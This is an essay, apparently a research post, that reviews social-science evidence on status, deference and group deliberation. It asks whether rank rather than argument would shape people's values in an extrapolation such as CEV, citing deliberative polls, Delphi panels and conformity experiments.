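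In "Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?" (2015), Anderson, Hildreth and Howland set four tests for a fundamental motive. It must affect people's long-term well-being and health, drive many kinds of behaviour, be more than a by-product of another motive, and appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They conclude that the desire for status passes all four, though they admit that cross-cultural research is scant.

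Much of their evidence concerns well-being. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status averaged 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. When business students left their classmates for a first job, their well-being rose or fell with their status. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, people who felt respected were happier in every region, and feeling accepted did not fully explain the difference.

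In the review, Anderson and colleagues also describe findings that would count against their hypothesis. It would be seriously weakened if people could gain or lose status with "cool indifference". But an analysis of 208 experiments found that the stress hormone cortisol rose more than three times as much when other people could judge the participants. Those participants may simply have feared rejection. Anderson and colleagues reply that most of the experiments tested competence in public, and that looking incompetent clearly lowers people's status but may not lose them friends. The hypothesis would also be weakened if status stopped predicting well-being once researchers accounted for how accepted people felt, but in the studies that checked, status still predicted it.

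I find this fairly convincing about respect, but respect needn't produce a rank order. The survey asked people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and in principle everyone in a group could say yes. A contest requires people who want *more* respect than others get. *Striving for superiority* provides some evidence that people do want this. In an experiment with 226 people, participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it.

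However, not everyone wants to be at the top. In one laboratory study in the review, 88% of participants wanted first or second place in their group, but in a study of existing groups, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top. The reviewers explain that people chose a lower place when they thought the group expected it of them. Even if everyone wanted to lead, a leader would emerge only if something also made others defer.

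### Guessing who is competent

In the mid-twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Bales and his associates studied small groups working on a shared task. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1965), in *Status Characteristics and Expectation States*, report that even when the members had the same age, sex, colour, education and occupation, the groups tended to develop a stable rank order. Members who got more chances to contribute also received better evaluations and had more influence over the final decision. The order often emerged with some tension and conflict, but once settled, it carried over to the group's other activities.

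Berger and his colleagues developed *expectation states theory* to explain such results. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe have to solve a problem together and all want to succeed. Each needs to work out fairly soon whose suggestions to take seriously, but none of them has worked with the others before. Chloe happens to speak first and sounds sure of herself, so Ana and Ben guess that she is good at this. They ask for her opinion more often, which gives her more chances to say something useful. They think better of an idea when it comes from her, and they give way when she disagrees. By the end of the hour, Chloe has contributed most, so their guess looks correct.

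Ben might have done as well with the same number of chances, but nobody is likely to find out. *Expectation States Theory* explains that expectations tend to be stable once formed, because the behaviour they produce reinforces them. In *Behavior, Expectations and Status* (2010), researchers controlled both people's behaviour and their status across ten experimental conditions. The theory's predictions accounted for about 72% of the variation in the results, with a closer fit for women than for men.

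A rank order can form around a cue that has almost nothing to do with the task. In three-man Air Force crews, military rank affected who influenced whom on four different tasks, even when the men had never worked together and even though some of the tasks had little to do with being an officer. An extrapolation could hide military rank, but hiding every difference in voice, speed and confidence would be much harder.

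Berger and colleagues limit their theory to tasks on which people can succeed or fail and must rely on one another. Friends chatting for pleasure don't have to judge each other's ability. How extrapolated people see morality may affect whether they have to judge each other's. If they think there is a right answer about the galaxies, they will want to know who is good at finding it. If Ana thinks she is only working out what she herself wants, she has less reason to care whether Chloe is better at it.

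Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff tested whether assertive people benefit from such guesses. In the first study in *does dominant equal competent* (2009), 17 teams of four students had 45 minutes to design a mock environmental charity or a commercial website, with a $400 prize for the winning team. Members rated one another's influence and competence, and the more assertive ones seemed more competent even when they weren't.

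Anderson and Kilduff call these people dominant, meaning that they acted assertively, not that they threatened anyone. Teammates deferred to them because they considered them competent, which is closer to what Henrich and Gil-White call prestige.

It is hard to judge who is good at designing a charity, so in a second study teams competed on maths problems. Management Issues' *survival of the loudest* quotes Anderson as saying that the most assertive quarter gave answers 63% of the time and the least assertive quarter 36% of the time, although both groups were equally competent. These percentages don't show whose answers were accepted, but they explain how assertive people could come to look competent, since their teammates heard nearly twice as many answers from them. The sessions were short and the members barely knew each other, so the studies can't show how long a mistaken reputation would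 last.

### What keeps the leader from taking everything

*The Origins of Status Hierarchies* (2002), by the sociologist Roger Gould, offers an explanation of why one person rarely ends up with all the attention, even if people give more of it to whoever already has it. In his model, people judge one another's quality partly by how much attention others pay them, but they also dislike giving attention that the other person doesn't return.

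Cantillan (2026), in *Status Without Intent*, sets out the mathematics. Ana's benefit from paying attention to Chloe is:

*aq* − *sa*(*a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the attention Ana gives Chloe, *b* is the attention Chloe gives Ana, *q* is Chloe's quality as Ana sees it, and *s* is how much people mind lopsided attention. If each of them chooses the amount that is best for her given what the other does, the result is:

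*a* = (2 × Chloe's quality + Ana's quality) / 3*s*

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a quality of 1, Chloe has a quality of 1.2, and *s* is 1. Ana and Ben each give Chloe 1.13 units of attention and get 1.07 back. Chloe receives 2.27 units in total, while Ana and Ben receive 2.07 each. So Chloe is 20% better but gets only about 10% more attention. When people judge quality for themselves, their dislike of unreturned attention keeps the differences in attention smaller than the differences in quality.

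Social influence works in the opposite direction, widening differences in standing. Ana notices that Ben gives Chloe slightly more attention than he gives Ana, concludes that Chloe must be better than she thought, and gives Chloe more attention herself. Ben notices this in turn. When people rely heavily on each other's judgments and don't much mind being ignored, tiny differences in quality can grow into large differences in standing. Gould argues that real groups settle in between, with a clear ranking but without one person getting all the attention.

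Nobody in this model is trying to gain status. So Wei Dai's account of morality as a status game may be right that people will end up ranked, even if it is wrong about their motives.

Gould derived six predictions from the model. For example, people should give more attention to those above them than they get back, and the difference should grow with the distance in rank. He compared the predictions with three existing data sets. All six held in Bales's data on task groups, which showed how often each member spoke to each of the others.

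The 17 members of a fraternity ranked one another by friendliness every week for 15 weeks. The further apart two members were in rank, the more unequal their attachment to each other tended to be, and this correlation rose from 0.52 in the first week to 0.80 by the end of the semester.

The Dionne quintuplets, five genetically identical girls, started out about as equal as people can. Researchers counted how often each girl approached each of her sisters to play over almost two years, and the girls developed a clear ranking. But identical genes don't make children equally healthy or bold, and a popular playmate doesn't necessarily change what her sisters believe. The fraternity data have a similar limitation because they concern friendship.

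Other work suggests that Gould's model is incomplete. Ridgeway and Nakagawa argue in *Is Deference the Price of Being Seen as Reasonable?* that groups give people who defer a small amount of respect, because deferring makes them look reasonable. Deference would then be less of a sacrifice than Gould assumed, and low-ranking members would have a reason to accept their place. Manzo and Baldassarri (2015) found in *Heuristics, Interactions, and Status Hierarchies* that earlier models combining social influence with reciprocity only partly reproduced real hierarchies. Their own model adds rules of thumb, differences between people, and a tendency to mix with others of similar rank.

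Groups also don't always form a complete ranking. In an older model by John Skvoretz and Thomas Fararo, people form a view of who outranks whom by taking part in exchanges or watching them. Cantillan's *How Hierarchies Emerge in Groups* gives an example in which six people need only nine remarks to settle the order of all 15 pairs. Fourteen of those orderings came from bystanders watching. When watching had a weaker effect, groups took longer, and some runs of the model never produced a consistent order from top to bottom.

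### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

The small-group studies show that rank tends to appear, but each group formed only once, so they can't show whether the same person would come out on top again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let a ranking form repeatedly from the same starting point, using songs in place of people.

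The experiments had 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world. In one experiment the songs were arranged randomly, and in another the most downloaded songs appeared at the top of a list.

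In both experiments, downloads were spread more unequally among songs in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no download counts, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Both the inequality and the variation between worlds were greater when the most downloaded songs were listed first. A follow-up with 2,930 participants from quite different backgrounds gave similar results.

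Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity among people choosing independently, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' shares varied the most between worlds, so even when a song was clearly among the best, no one could predict whether it would be a modest success or a huge one.

This experiment is unusually close to the choice between individual and social extrapolation. The people who saw no counts resemble people extrapolated alone, and the eight worlds resemble eight runs of a shared development. If values behaved like songs, a value that hardly anyone would reach alone would seldom win when people developed together, which should reassure anyone who fears that a charismatic speaker could talk humanity into anything. But many values that a moderate number of people would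 reach alone could win or lose by luck. The AI would see this as spread and could leave those questions open.

This result may not carry over to people extrapolating their values together. The participants never spoke to each other, so nobody could explain why a song was good. They also had nothing at stake, while people deciding what to do with the galaxies would care a great deal and might check more carefully before following the crowd. But the researchers expected social influence to be far stronger outside the experiment, because they had left out advertising, critics and conversation.

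### Which causes would survive idealization

Nobody has experimented on idealized people, so I can only infer whether they would form rank orders. For each apparent cause of rank, I consider what would remain of it if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. As before, I assume that people are improved before they meet.

**Uncertainty about ability** is the main cause of rank orders in expectation states theory, and "knew more" should remove much of it. If Ana knew that Chloe was right about maths no more often than Ben, Chloe's confident manner would no longer impress her. But real differences in ability would remain, and people would know about them. If Chloe understood galaxies best, everyone would listen to her for a good reason, and the group might be more unequal than one whose members were still guessing who knew most.

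Knowing more is less helpful for identifying who has good moral judgment, because nobody can score moral advice the way they can score maths answers. Unless the AI knew moral truths and could tell people what they were, even very well-informed people might have to judge a moral adviser by her manner, how she lives and her following.

**Scarce attention** forces people to choose whom to hear, and they might still have to choose if they "thought faster". Someone with a free afternoon could listen to all 48 songs and ignore the download counts. But if each of eight billion people took one minute to explain their view to Ana, listening would take her about 15,000 years. If she thought a million times faster, she could finish in less than six days. But the speakers would also be thinking a million times faster and would have far more to say, so Ana might still hear only a tiny fraction of it.

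Speed would help more if people ran out of new things to say, as they may well do on a narrow question. The AI could also remove repetitions. It would then have to decide which arguments count as the same and in what order to present the rest, but it could make both decisions without considering who was famous.

**Time pressure** is probably the easiest cause to remove. Anderson and Kilduff's students had 45 minutes, and extrapolated people could have as long as they needed. But rank orders seem to form even without deadlines. The quintuplets had none, and in the fraternity, lopsided attachments matched differences in rank more closely at the end of the semester than at the start. With more time, people can correct a bad first impression, but the impression can also become self-confirming. More time would help most if people used it to hear from those they had overlooked.

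**Material dependence** is different, because none of the clauses mentions it. It disappears because modelled people don't need food or wages, not because their character improves. This should weaken dominance, since nobody can threaten to fire or starve anyone else, but it may have little effect on prestige. Ridgeway argues that status rests mainly on shared cultural beliefs about who deserves esteem, not directly on material arrangements, and those beliefs could survive even if everyone had plenty. People would also have a reason to seek influence, because what the AI did for each of them would depend on what the others came to want.

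**The wish for esteem** is the hardest to predict. The clause "were more the people we wished we were" would remove it from people who are ashamed of it, and many probably are ashamed of wanting to be above their friends. Fewer would disown the wish for respect, because respect is closely tied to happiness. So the clause might turn a wish for superiority into a wish for equal respect, which everyone could satisfy at once. But people's wishes about themselves differ, and someone raised in a culture of honour may wish they cared *more* about their good name.

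The improvement might also not last. In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues review, researchers told randomly chosen participants that they were highly respected figures in their industry. Those participants then cared more than the others about being treated with respect in a negotiation. If this holds generally, someone could enter the shared development with little interest in status and come to want it after being admired for a while.

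Removing the wish for esteem could even make the ranking steeper. In Gould's model, people limit the attention they give the most admired person because it hurts to give attention and get none in return, and that hurt is partly wounded pride. A humble person might be content to admire Chloe without hearing from her. If everyone were this humble but still judged Chloe by how much others admired her, little would stop her from getting nearly all the attention. An extrapolation that removed people's vanity would therefore also need to make them better at judging speakers for themselves.

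## Does rank or argument change moral views in discussion?

Rank orders would do little harm to an extrapolation if everyone still made up their own mind. We therefore need evidence that rank affects what people conclude. Many studies measure something slightly different, such as whom the others call influential or how long people speak, and someone can speak at length without changing anyone's opinion.

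### Speaking time and influence

Juries are a natural place to look for the effect of rank, because every juror has one vote whatever their job. In 1957, Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins studied occupation, sex and influence in mock juries. According to *Jury Research in America*, small-group studies from this period found that jurors in a simulated civil case reproduced the differences in status between men and women from outside the jury room. An attempt to repeat this with a criminal case produced conflicting reports of how much men and women participated. In a dissertation on jurors, Dow found that higher-status jurors tended to play a different role from the rest. But he suspected that some findings about small groups don't apply to juries, whose members are supposed to be equals.

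Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, ran a larger experiment on a moral question. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose the "most just" way to redistribute money its members would later earn. The options ranged from letting everyone keep their own earnings to dividing everything equally. Members didn't yet know what the work would be, which an earlier version of the experiment had used to imitate Rawls's original position. They talked for about 25 minutes without a moderator and then voted by secret ballot. A dice roll determined whether the group needed a majority or had to be unanimous.

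If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have had 20% of the conversation. The actual averages depended on both the number of women and the voting rule:

| Group | Rule | Each man's share | Each woman's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman, four men | Majority | 21.8% | 13.0% |
| One woman, four men | Unanimity | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| Four women, one man | Majority | 18.3% | 20.4% |
| Four women, one man | Unanimity | 28.9% | 17.8% |

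In a 25-minute discussion under majority rule, a lone woman would have spoken for just over three minutes and each man for about five and a half. A unanimity rule helped her because the others needed her consent. It also helped lone men, who used it to speak far more than their share. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when groups had few women and used majority rule, interruptions tended to count against women who were speaking, who then lost influence in their own eyes and others'.

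After the discussion, each member named the most influential person in the group. Under majority rule, a lone woman never got the most votes. People who talked more got more votes, which fits expectation states theory. But people whose original preference matched the group's decision also got more votes, so members may have named someone for being on the winning side, even if that person had persuaded nobody.

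Karpowitz and colleagues chose to study speech and perceived influence rather than whose preferences won. Other research on gender in groups found that groups in which women had more authority were more generous to the poor. This is some of the best evidence that rank can change a moral conclusion. However, group members may have credited women with authority because the women argued for generosity and the group agreed.

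Participation can also change without affecting the average outcome. In *The Effect on Jury Deliberations and Decisions in Mock Criminal Cases*, Friedman and Shaver compared juries of six and twelve, some of which had to be unanimous. Jurors participated least in the juries of twelve that didn't need unanimity, but neither size nor voting rule had an observable effect on the conviction rate.

Unequal speaking time is also a problem because a group can't consider an argument that nobody makes. *Representation through Participation* mentions an experiment by Sommers in which racially diverse mock juries were more likely than all-white ones to discuss racial issues openly. If some of those jurors had stayed silent, the others might have missed these issues. People who "knew more" would have less of this problem, since they would already know what the silent members could have told them. But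 they could still give the most talkative person more weight than that person's arguments deserved.

### Following the majority

A second group of experiments tests whether people change their moral judgments to match those around them. Most build on Solomon Asch's work, in which people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of lines because everyone else had given it. Kundu and Cummins (2013) applied Asch's method to moral decisions and found that people conformed on these too. In *Conformorality*, Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012) compared moral norms with social norms and norms of decency, and found that people conform even on moral norms, especially when they strongly feel the presence of others.

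These experiments show the influence of a majority, which is different from deference to someone of high rank. Suppose that Dina supports memory editing at 0.9 and meets five strangers who are all at 0.3. If she gives all six opinions equal weight, her new view is:

(0.9 + 5 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.4

She has gone from strong support to mild opposition, although she doesn't think any of the strangers is wiser than she is. Removing every difference in rank would leave this effect in place. The effect would also favour whichever view was most common at the start, perhaps including prejudices that people would have abandoned if they had thought alone.

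People can also agree in public without changing their minds. In one set of experiments, groups of four or five people judged moral dilemmas privately, then together, and then privately again. In face-to-face discussion, the groups made more utilitarian judgments than their members made privately before or after, meaning that the groups were more willing to accept breaking a moral rule to benefit the greatest number. So at least part of the shift did not last beyond the group decision. A CEV based on people's private values would be less exposed to this effect than one based on a vote at the end of a meeting.

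Other changes in private views do remain after discussion. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports that members' private ratings of moral dilemmas were closer together after deliberation than before. Whether the ratings came before or after deliberation explained about 35% of the variation in how much members disagreed, a large effect. But convergence alone can't show whether members found a good argument, adopted the majority's view or followed the most admired person in the group, because any of these would bring their ratings closer together.

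People are sometimes less likely to conform when they hold an attitude for strong moral reasons. University students with greater moral competence also tended to conform less, though the correlation was weak. Idealized people might therefore resist a majority better than the participants in these experiments did, but a weak correlation among students is a poor basis for predicting how much better.

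### Twenty-one deliberative polls

The best evidence against the worry about rank comes from Deliberative Polling, a format developed by political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers invite a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, and randomly assign them to small, lightly moderated groups. The groups question a panel of experts. Participants record their views on anonymous questionnaires before and after the event.

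Political scientists have combined the results of 21 such polls, held mostly in Britain and the United States, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Since each group discussed several issues, they could examine 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They asked whether groups moved towards the views of their socially advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated and the better off. On each issue, a participant's attitude lay between 0 and 1. If the advantaged members began above the group's average, then:

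domination = group average after − group average before

If the advantaged members began below the average, the sign is reversed, so a positive number always means that the group moved toward their original view.

Groups moved in that direction 45% to 49% of the time, depending on which advantage the researchers considered. Average domination was 0.008 for sex, −0.013 for education and almost exactly zero for income, even though the average participant's attitude moved by about 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

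On average, groups also moved slightly towards the middle, rather than towards extremes as some theories of group discussion predict. Members' views became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually by very little.

The researchers conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits of arguments. If people had mainly been seeking approval or following the socially advantaged, the results should have shown a consistent pattern. The absence of such a pattern is good evidence against domination by class or sex, but weaker evidence that arguments persuaded people. For example, two groups might both start with an average of 0.5, with their advantaged members above that. A wealthy dentist charms everyone in the first group and raises its average to 0.7, while an unemployed bus driver charms everyone in the second and lowers its average to 0.3. Domination is 0.2 in the first group and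 −0.2 in the second, so it averages zero, even though one person's charm determined the result in each group.

Income and education mattered little in well-run groups, which is still reassuring for a long reflection. The bigger worry for CEV is the prestige that somebody like Chloe gains during the discussion, which the polls didn't measure.

The findings from the polls and the redistribution experiment can both be right, because the studies measured different things in different settings. The groups in Karpowitz and colleagues' experiment had no moderator or expert panel, and they had to reach a decision. In the polls, participants did not have to agree, and organizers discouraged shows of hands. A woman in a poll could also have said little and still affected the result, because the men remembered what she did say or because the same point was in the briefing papers.

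CEV doesn't ask people to reach a joint decision either, but it acts only on wishes that cohere, so people who knew this would have a reason to seek agreement. If Emil cares a lot about protecting one distant galaxy, he might soften his views on memory editing to win Dina's support. The modelled people could therefore feel some of the pressure to agree that the polls were designed to avoid.

### When arguments beat confidence

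Confidence is one of the easiest ways to gain standing among strangers, so it matters whether a good argument can outweigh it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this with puzzles that have definite answers. In one, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

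Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading one argument supposedly written by another participant. They couldn't see or hear this person, and the argument included no signs of confidence. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle abandoned the right answer after reading an argument for the wrong one. People who were more confident in a wrong answer were no less likely to give it up.

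One control tested whether people were responding to the logic or to an argument that sounded clever. The researchers changed the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" became correct, then showed people the argument that had worked for the original puzzle. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind. This is strong evidence that they could tell when the argument applied.

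In a further experiment, students worked on the original puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Eleven of the groups in the analysis included someone who had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In four of them, that person had not been the most confident member. Many participants could then solve similar puzzles alone, which they couldn't have done if they had merely deferred to someone.

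Ten-year-olds did almost as well on two arithmetic problems. When a child with the right answer was not the most confident in the group, the group still got it right in 11 of 12 cases. On a third problem, about a stamp collector who buys and sells, groups succeeded in only 4 of 7 such cases, although checking the answer was just as easy and only required adding and subtracting the payments. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children found it hard to contradict a confident classmate whose wrong answer also felt right. They also report an older experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek on easy maths problems, in which 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer when the more confident partner was wrong.

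Discussion helps partly because people can explain an answer that looks wrong at first. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the surprising answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on Salganik, Dodds and Watts's music experiment, in which nobody could talk.

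Moral questions often lack the agreed answer that made arguments so powerful here. Trouche and colleagues point out that on some reasoning problems, arguments for the textbook answer are no more convincing than arguments against it. These tend to be problems whose answer experts have long disputed. If arguments are less reliable at settling questions that experts dispute, they should be even weaker on many moral questions.

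Parts of a moral argument can still be checked. Suppose Ana believes both that humanity should use every galaxy and that it should never destroy anything it can't replace. Ben can show her that these principles conflict, and whether he is right doesn't depend on his status. But he can't prove which one she should give up. If she then follows Chloe's advice because of Chloe's prestige, she will have resolved the conflict by deferring to status, even though she discovered it through argument.

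### Confident people in the middle

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) studied disagreements where nobody could look up the answer. Live crowds in two countries, with 3,288 participants in one study and 582 in another, judged whether controversial actions were acceptable, then discussed the cases in groups of three and tried to agree. Groups that reached consensus often contained people who held extreme views with little confidence, along with someone who was confident in a moderate view. The researchers call these moderates "confident grays" and found that they had the most influence. They credit consensus to mediation in which the confident grays played an important part.

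Influence was therefore unequal, but the most influential people weren't necessarily those with the highest status. Moderates have an advantage unrelated to prestige. Suppose three people rate an action's acceptability at 0, 5 and 10. If they agree on 5, the first and third each move 5 points, for a total of 10. If they agree on 0, the other two move 5 and 10 points, for a total of 15. The middle position requires the least total movement, even if everyone has the same status. But confidence also mattered, so this can't be the whole explanation. The others may have taken confidence as a sign of good judgment.

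A compromise on a moral question can still be wrong. If one person in a group thinks slavery is fine, another thinks it is wrong and a third thinks it is sometimes acceptable, a confident moderate who wins the others over to the middle view would lead the group to a wrong answer.

Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran (2021), in *Moral Discourse Boosts Confidence in Moral Judgments*, found that discussing moral questions also made people more confident in their views. Some philosophers hold that you should become less confident when you discover that an equally capable person disagrees with you. The added confidence could still be reasonable, since someone who has heard and answered objections has reason to be somewhat surer. But if people become surer just because they have talked, a CEV will treat their wishes as clearer and stronger than their reasons justify, and may act where it should have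 left a question open.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links people's changes of opinion after deliberation to their selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, though the strength of the link depends on how one defines a good argument. This supports the optimistic view, but the association doesn't by itself show whether argument or rank changed people's views. Well-educated people may offer better-organized arguments and also receive more deference, so a listener who followed status alone would often end up on the side with the better reasoning.

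Researchers could separate the effects of rank and argument by having speakers of high and low standing give the same good argument to some listeners and the same bad one to others. If only the argument's quality mattered, listeners' views would not vary with the speaker's standing. The study of quotations that Jiménez and Mesoudi review varied the supposed speaker in this way, but a good test would use a question that people care about and check their views again months later.

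### From an afternoon to a lifetime

Experiments on discussion usually last minutes or hours. CEV depends on what people would want if they had grown up together, which could mean decades of shared experience, and no study comes close to that length. An influence too weak to notice in one conversation could become very large if it always pushed in the same direction.

Suppose Ana thinks humanity should leave 30% of the galaxies alone, while Chloe thinks 90% and never changes her mind. Each time they talk, Ana's view moves 1% of the remaining distance towards Chloe's, only because she admires Chloe. After one conversation, Ana's view is 30.6%, a change that few experiments could detect. After 100 conversations it is about 68%, and after 500 it is almost 90%.

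Arguments could accumulate in the same way. Suppose that good arguments support 30, and that in each conversation they also pull Ana 3% of the way back towards it. The two influences balance when:

0.01 × (90 − *x*) = 0.03 × (*x* − 30)

This gives *x* = 45, so Ana ends up much closer to what the arguments support, however many conversations she has. If arguments don't favour any answer, nothing offsets the influence of rank and she ends up at 90. Over a lifetime, the relative strength of the two influences therefore matters more than the size of either in one afternoon. The puzzle experiments suggest that argument is much stronger than rank on questions people can check. On other questions, its advantage could be small or absent.

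There is a little evidence about moral change over longer periods. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* compares people who discuss politics often with those who rarely do. Frequent discussion goes with more liberal opinions among liberals but makes little systematic difference among conservatives. The researchers explain this with the moral argument theory of opinion change rather than with polarization. In this theory, discussion gradually moves both groups in the same direction, and liberals who discuss politics often reach the new opinions first. The researchers cite data from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, in which liberals' and conservatives' moral opinions follow a common path.

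If the theory is right, arguments can slowly change a whole society's morals even when most conversations seem to change no one's mind, which is roughly what Yudkowsky hopes for. But people with strong opinions may just talk about politics more, and similar changes in people's views don't show what caused them. An opinion could also spread because admired people held it first.

Idealization would probably increase the influence of argument more than that of rank. People who thought faster and knew more would make fewer mistakes like the one about the stamp collector, and would be better at noticing when a confident speaker had no case. They would also settle their factual disputes early, leaving the questions that argument does least to resolve. Over a simulated lifetime, Ana's slight admiration for Chloe would have the most time to affect her views on those questions.

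## Can discussion keep its benefits when rank is hidden or restrained?

Admiration for a speaker matters most on questions that arguments can't settle. A designer of CEV might therefore try to remove the admiration and keep the arguments. People would still influence one another as they developed, but the procedure would keep rank from adding to that influence.

Suppose the city official receives an unsigned message explaining that one religion requires burial within a day. Unlike a library, the sender can answer his objections. Ana can likewise hear Chloe's reasons about the galaxies without learning whose they are or how many people accept them. People don't have to stop being vain first, and Ana doesn't have to work out whether Chloe deserves her admiration. People could also admit things Wei Dai thinks they now keep quiet, such as holding a moral view because their friends admire it.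 A simulation could enforce these limits more strictly than any real institution, since its designer can stop the modelled people from gossiping outside the discussion.

### Agreements and lotteries

People in a long reflection would have to agree on such limits themselves. Christiano thinks a whole society could adopt the kind of agreement against manipulation he suggests for Alice and Bob, or divide into communities with their own agreements. They may want to do so fairly early if they suspect someone is manipulating the social contract to gain power. But members of a larger community have more chances to exploit or evade the rules, and more people whose attention they can compete for.

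The limits would also hurt some people more than others. A ban on political advertising hurts the rich, and a ban on shouting hurts people whose views sound best in a shouting match. Christiano notes that these people may use their advantages while they still can, to prevent any agreement. One commenter worried that persuasion could become so powerful that one person couldn't tell whether another was arguing in good faith. Small groups whose members trusted one another could still deliberate, but outsiders would have no reason to believe what they reported.

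The designer of a CEV could impose rules without these negotiations, but would still have to define manipulation, which is much harder than specifying that all names be hidden.

A 2025 forum proposal is meant to weaken the motive for seeking influence. Organizers would randomly form 20 groups of philosophers, later choose one group at random, and act on its conclusions only after a 30-year delay. The proposer compared this with leaving the matter to philosophers connected to AI laboratories, who might stay honest because people may never listen to them, or may listen only in the distant future. The lottery and the delay would reproduce these conditions. The other participant in the exchange thought such plans move the problem back a step, because people then have to make sure the system making the decision has good aims.

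The lottery also gives groups no reason to exaggerate, an advantage the proposer didn't mention. Suppose a group thinks humanity should leave 30% of the galaxies alone and expects the other 19 groups to answer 0%. If an AI averaged the answers, an honest answer of 30% would produce a result of 1.5%, and the group could raise this to 5% by answering 100%. Under a lottery, exaggerating wouldn't help, because if the group won, people would leave 100% of the galaxies alone instead of the 30% it wanted.

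However, a philosopher who wants the others in the room to admire her can get that the same afternoon, without waiting 30 years or winning a lottery. Her group may then follow her, and if the draw picks that group, her prestige decides the outcome. An extrapolation could do better by comparing all 20 answers.

### Anonymous rounds

The best-studied way of hiding rank is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation began developing in the early 1950s for panels of experts. In such panels, the most talkative member tends to have the most influence. Dalkey writes in *Delphi* (1967) that studies had found no significant correlation between a member's influence on the group and competence at the problem.

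Delphi replaces the meeting with questionnaires. Each expert privately estimates, say, the year a technology will arrive. The organizers tell everyone the median estimate and the range containing the middle half of the answers. They ask experts far from the median for their reasons, circulate a summary and invite counterarguments. After several rounds, the final median is the group's answer, so the experts never have to agree.

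Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, compared this procedure with face-to-face discussion, using questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Two groups of five graduate students each answered 10 questions by questionnaire and 10 by discussion. The questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions and the discussion answer on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people first received anonymous feedback, which improved the group's median on 8 of 20 questions and worsened it on 4. They then talked in twos and threes, which improved the median on 9 questions and worsened it on 8.

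These experiments were tiny, and their results seem to conflict with those of the much larger one by Navajas and colleagues, in which talking in groups of five clearly helped. But that experiment compared discussion with no discussion, not with anonymous rounds. Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed later studies and found that Delphi beat ordinary interacting groups in five, lost in one and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured procedures, and they warn that laboratory versions differ in important ways from the original. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

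Hiding rank probably doesn't make estimates worse, and it may make them better. It's less clear that arguments cause the improvement. In Dalkey's experiments, most feedback beyond the bare statistics was "at best ineffective", though he never tried giving people hard facts. Much of the improvement in individual scores came from people with wild guesses moving towards the median. His two reports conflict on whether the feedback mattered. In the earlier one, people who only reconsidered their answers did as well as those who received feedback, but in the later one, reconsidering alone brought no improvement.

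Moving towards the median is sensible when you don't know the answer to a factual question, such as how many telephones there were in Africa. On a moral question, it could just mean giving in to the majority, and anonymity doesn't prevent that. Dalkey tested only factual questions, but he mentions some evidence that people converge very little after feedback when they are expressing personal values. A defender of anonymous discussion could welcome this, because it suggests that people don't abandon their values just because they see a median. But it also suggests that exchanging numbers won't provide the moral growth that Yudkowsky hopes for.

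Dalkey proposed three signs that a group making a value judgment is estimating something real: its answers aren't scattered arbitrarily, they converge with feedback, and a similar group reaches similar results. But two villages that had competed for generations over filial piety could show all three signs.

### Writing instead of talking

Most discussion requires arguments as well as numbers, and people can exchange arguments in writing without seeing or hearing each other. Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991) compared email with face-to-face meetings in groups of one high-status member and three low-status members. In person, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to recommend a decision, which gave that member extra influence. Over email, participation was more equal, and low-status members were about as likely as the high-status member to recommend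 a decision first.

Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1995) found instead that status differences persisted when groups communicated by computer. The two results needn't conflict. Writing removes some of the cues that help a confident person take over, such as a loud voice or a seat at the head of the table, but it doesn't hide who is who. If Ana knows that Chloe wrote a message, or can guess it from the wording, she can defer to Chloe as easily as she would in person. Writing alone is therefore a much weaker protection than anonymity.

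### Who sees whose answer

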